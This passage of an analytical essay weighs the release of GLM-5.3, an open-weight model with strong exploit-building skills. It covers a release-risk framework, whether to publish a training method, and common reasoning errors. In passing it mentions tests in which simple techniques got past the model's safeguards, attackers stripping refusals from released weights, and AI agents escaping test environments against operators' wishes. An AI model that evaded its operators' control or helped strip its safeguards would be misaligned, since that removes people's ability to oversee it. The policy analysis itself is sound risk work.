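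Some of what followed should not change the estimate. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman warned that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", but he had a commercial interest and offered no new measurement. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. This is a real weakness in the hosted service, but it adds little to the decision about weights, because anybody could expect attackers to remove the refusals.

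New evidence changes the judgement only if the developer could have had it in time. Otherwise it changes only what we know about the outcome. Z.ai had run GLM-5.3 on the same 41 ExploitBench tasks before the launch. It published only the average progress, but it probably knew how often the model produced a working attack. If knowing this would have raised the expected harm from 4.5 points to 6, two weeks was too short given what Z.ai knew, though not clearly too short given what outsiders knew.

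Moonshot and Tencent later reduced the hacking skills of their new models, so the next open model as good at building attacks as GLM-5.3 may come later than expected. If Z.ai brought that skill forward by six months instead of three, the best delay before release, at a harm of 4.5 points, would have been nearly three months instead of about six weeks. This makes the release more consequential in hindsight, but no more careless, because nobody could have foreseen the rivals' choices in August.

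The release of the smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, is harder to justify. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that its weights were out while those of the larger model were still to come, so the two-week wait seems not to have covered it in full. It has the plain MIT licence. By 2 September people had downloaded it 441,348 times, against 94,403 for the larger model, so an analyst who had judged only the larger model would have missed the version that most people downloaded. In Anthropic's test, Flash combined two publicly known flaws, one of them in Chrome, into a working attack for $20.40, with eight hours of work by the model and 20 minutes of a person's attention.

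### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

In November 2026 Concordia AI and Z.ai published a procedure for such decisions, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. In it, Tse and colleagues ask a developer to consider four dimensions:

- deployment environment, meaning where people will run the model and who can oversee it
- threat source, meaning who could cause harm with it, from ordinary users to groups with a developer's resources
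- enabling capability, meaning what the best-equipped of these could get out of the weights after altering them
- societal resilience, meaning how well a society can withstand the harm and recover.

A release crosses the threshold when the first three together outpace the fourth. The result puts the model in one of three zones. In the green zone the developer publishes the weights. In the yellow zone it restricts access or releases the model in stages, and in the red zone it suspends the release.

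GLM-5.3 would probably have fallen in the framework's yellow zone. Anyone could run it anywhere, and a skilled team could strip out the refusals and pass the altered copy to people with no skill. Its ability to build attacks had doubled, and Z.ai had told the public about only 53 of 2,436 flaws. Two weeks of access for vetted partners fits the yellow zone well. Publishing the full weights afterwards is harder to classify. The green zone requires the risk to be broadly acceptable even for maliciously altered copies, and the framework gives no measurable test for when a model may move from yellow to green.

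The framework is usefully stricter than the calculation above because it requires a test of the model after hostile retraining before any open release. The model card for *GLM-5.3* reports no such test. The framework also counts filtering dangerous material from the original training data among the most durable protections, since nobody can reactivate a skill that a model never learned. Z.ai could no longer do this for GLM-5.3, which inherited its base model, but it could still have left out the exercises that rewarded hacking.

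A weakness is that the zones depend on risk alone. The framework lists benefits for developers to weigh, but a very useful model and a useless one with the same risk would be in the same zone. It also measures a model against the resilience of "the receiving society", although published weights reach many societies. A country with good defences may be able to absorb the risk from GLM-5.3 while a hospital network elsewhere cannot.

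The framework leaves out race effects. This hardly matters for GLM-5.3, since the effect on the front-runner's lead was one of the smallest in the table. Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can't stop it, is a more serious omission. Tse and colleagues include red lines for it but leave it out of the risks they analyse, because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release. That fairly describes 2026, when the best-known escapes from test environments involved closed laboratories' agents. But a closed developer can shut down its own service, while nobody can recall every copy of a published model. Tse and colleagues promise to add the subject if the evidence changes, but that may be too late for models already released.

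Three of the framework's eight named contributors work at Z.ai, and the framework presents the GLM-5.3 release as an example of good practice. It states that Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Its only source for this is Z.ai's post on X of 14 August, which appeared before the evaluations ended and so can show only what the company planned. The acknowledgements include Wagner, who praised the release in the Reuters report. None of this makes the procedure wrong. Z.ai has endorsed a standard that its August documentation doesn't visibly meet, and others can hold it to that standard next time.

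### A training method instead of weights

Now suppose the leading closed laboratory discovers a training method that makes AI progress 25% faster and has to decide whether to publish it. The same factors apply, but most of those that decided the GLM-5.3 case don't matter here, because ransomware gangs and hospitals can't use a training method. Only rival laboratories with chips and data can use it immediately.

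GLM-5.3 shows how much such knowledge might be worth to them. The extra training alone raised its score on Terminal Bench 3.0, a test of long command-line tasks, from 4.6 to 28.3. Z.ai described parts of its recipe, including how AI agents built practice tasks and a separate agent graded the attempts. A rival would still have to pay for the computing power, which accounts for an unknown part of the gain.

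The front-runner's lead now matters most. Suppose the laboratory is five months ahead and its rivals would need a year to find the method themselves. All the figures here are invented.

1. If the laboratory keeps the method secret, it gains three months' worth of progress on its rivals in that year. It is then eight months' worth ahead at the old pace. Rivals who by then have the method too need 6.4 months to cover that distance.
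2. If it publishes, the distance stays at five months' worth, and rivals cover it in four months.

In Bostrom's example, the leader needs six months to build and test its controls. It would have just enough time for that if it kept its work secret, but not if it published.

This matters only if superintelligence is close at the end of the year and the laboratory would use its lead for safety work. With a 30% chance of the first and a 50% chance of the second, there is a 15% chance that publishing prevents a full pause. Suppose publishing would also bring superintelligence three months sooner, because other laboratories improve on the method. With the population figures and the 10% risk used earlier, publishing is worse for people now alive if the pause would have cut the risk of catastrophe by more than about 1.1 percentage points. If future generations count equally, the threshold is about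 0.015 percentage points.

So the verdict depends on how near the critical stage is and whether the leader would use its time well. For a wide range of estimates, it also depends on whose interests count. An analyst who focused on hackers and hospital software, as in the GLM-5.3 case, would be weighing the wrong factors. The laboratory could also announce how much faster it is progressing without revealing its method, though rivals would still learn that such a method exists.

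### Common errors

Z.ai published GLM-5.3's test scores, weights, code and an outline of its training, but withheld its training data and most of the flaws it had found. Someone who is simply "for" or "against" opening the model has not said which of these they mean. They are treating openness as a yes-or-no question, as is anyone whose argument would apply unchanged to a research paper, a hosted service and a file of weights.

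A baseline chosen to suit a conclusion is harder to spot, because the comparison itself can be accurate. GLM-5.3 scores 4.5 points higher than Kimi K3 on CyberGym and 22 points higher on ExploitBench, so a supporter of the release will prefer the first test and a critic the second. A supporter may also say that Mythos 5 was stronger, but Anthropic gave it only to vetted organisations, so a criminal couldn't just sign up. It helps to choose the comparison before seeing the scores, and to ask which models the attacker in question can get. Tse and colleagues observe that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with what is already available.

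Analysts usually count an effect twice when two factors are different names for the same event. For example, they might count a company's escape from dependence on one supplier under both "users' gains" and "less concentration of power". If the analyst had entered those 3 points twice, attackers would have had to do 8.7 points of harm a month, instead of 5.3, before keeping the weights closed looked better. To check for this, the analyst can describe what happens in the world for each line of the table and strike out any line that describes the same thing as another.

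The Straits Times cites an American government estimate that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading American systems. A downloadable model's lag behind the frontier is different from the leading laboratory's lead over its closest rival, so we can't conclude from this estimate that the laboratory could pause for four months.

"Someone else will release it anyway" is a reasonable argument for Z.ai to make, because it can't control Moonshot, but a poor one for the Chinese government, which can stop both companies. People who ignore this difference will tend to give a company and a regulator the same answer, even though the regulator's choice could delay the skill by years and the company's delays it by months.

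The last error is to hide a value judgement inside a forecast, which is easy to do with the points used in this section. "Harm by attackers: −3.5" combines a guess about how many attacks will happen with an opinion about how bad they are compared with the good that users get. Two analysts who expect the same numbers of closed hospitals and satisfied companies may still enter different figures. They can find out whether they disagree about the facts by first writing down what they expect in units such as attacks, days of lost treatment and money saved, and only then converting it into points.
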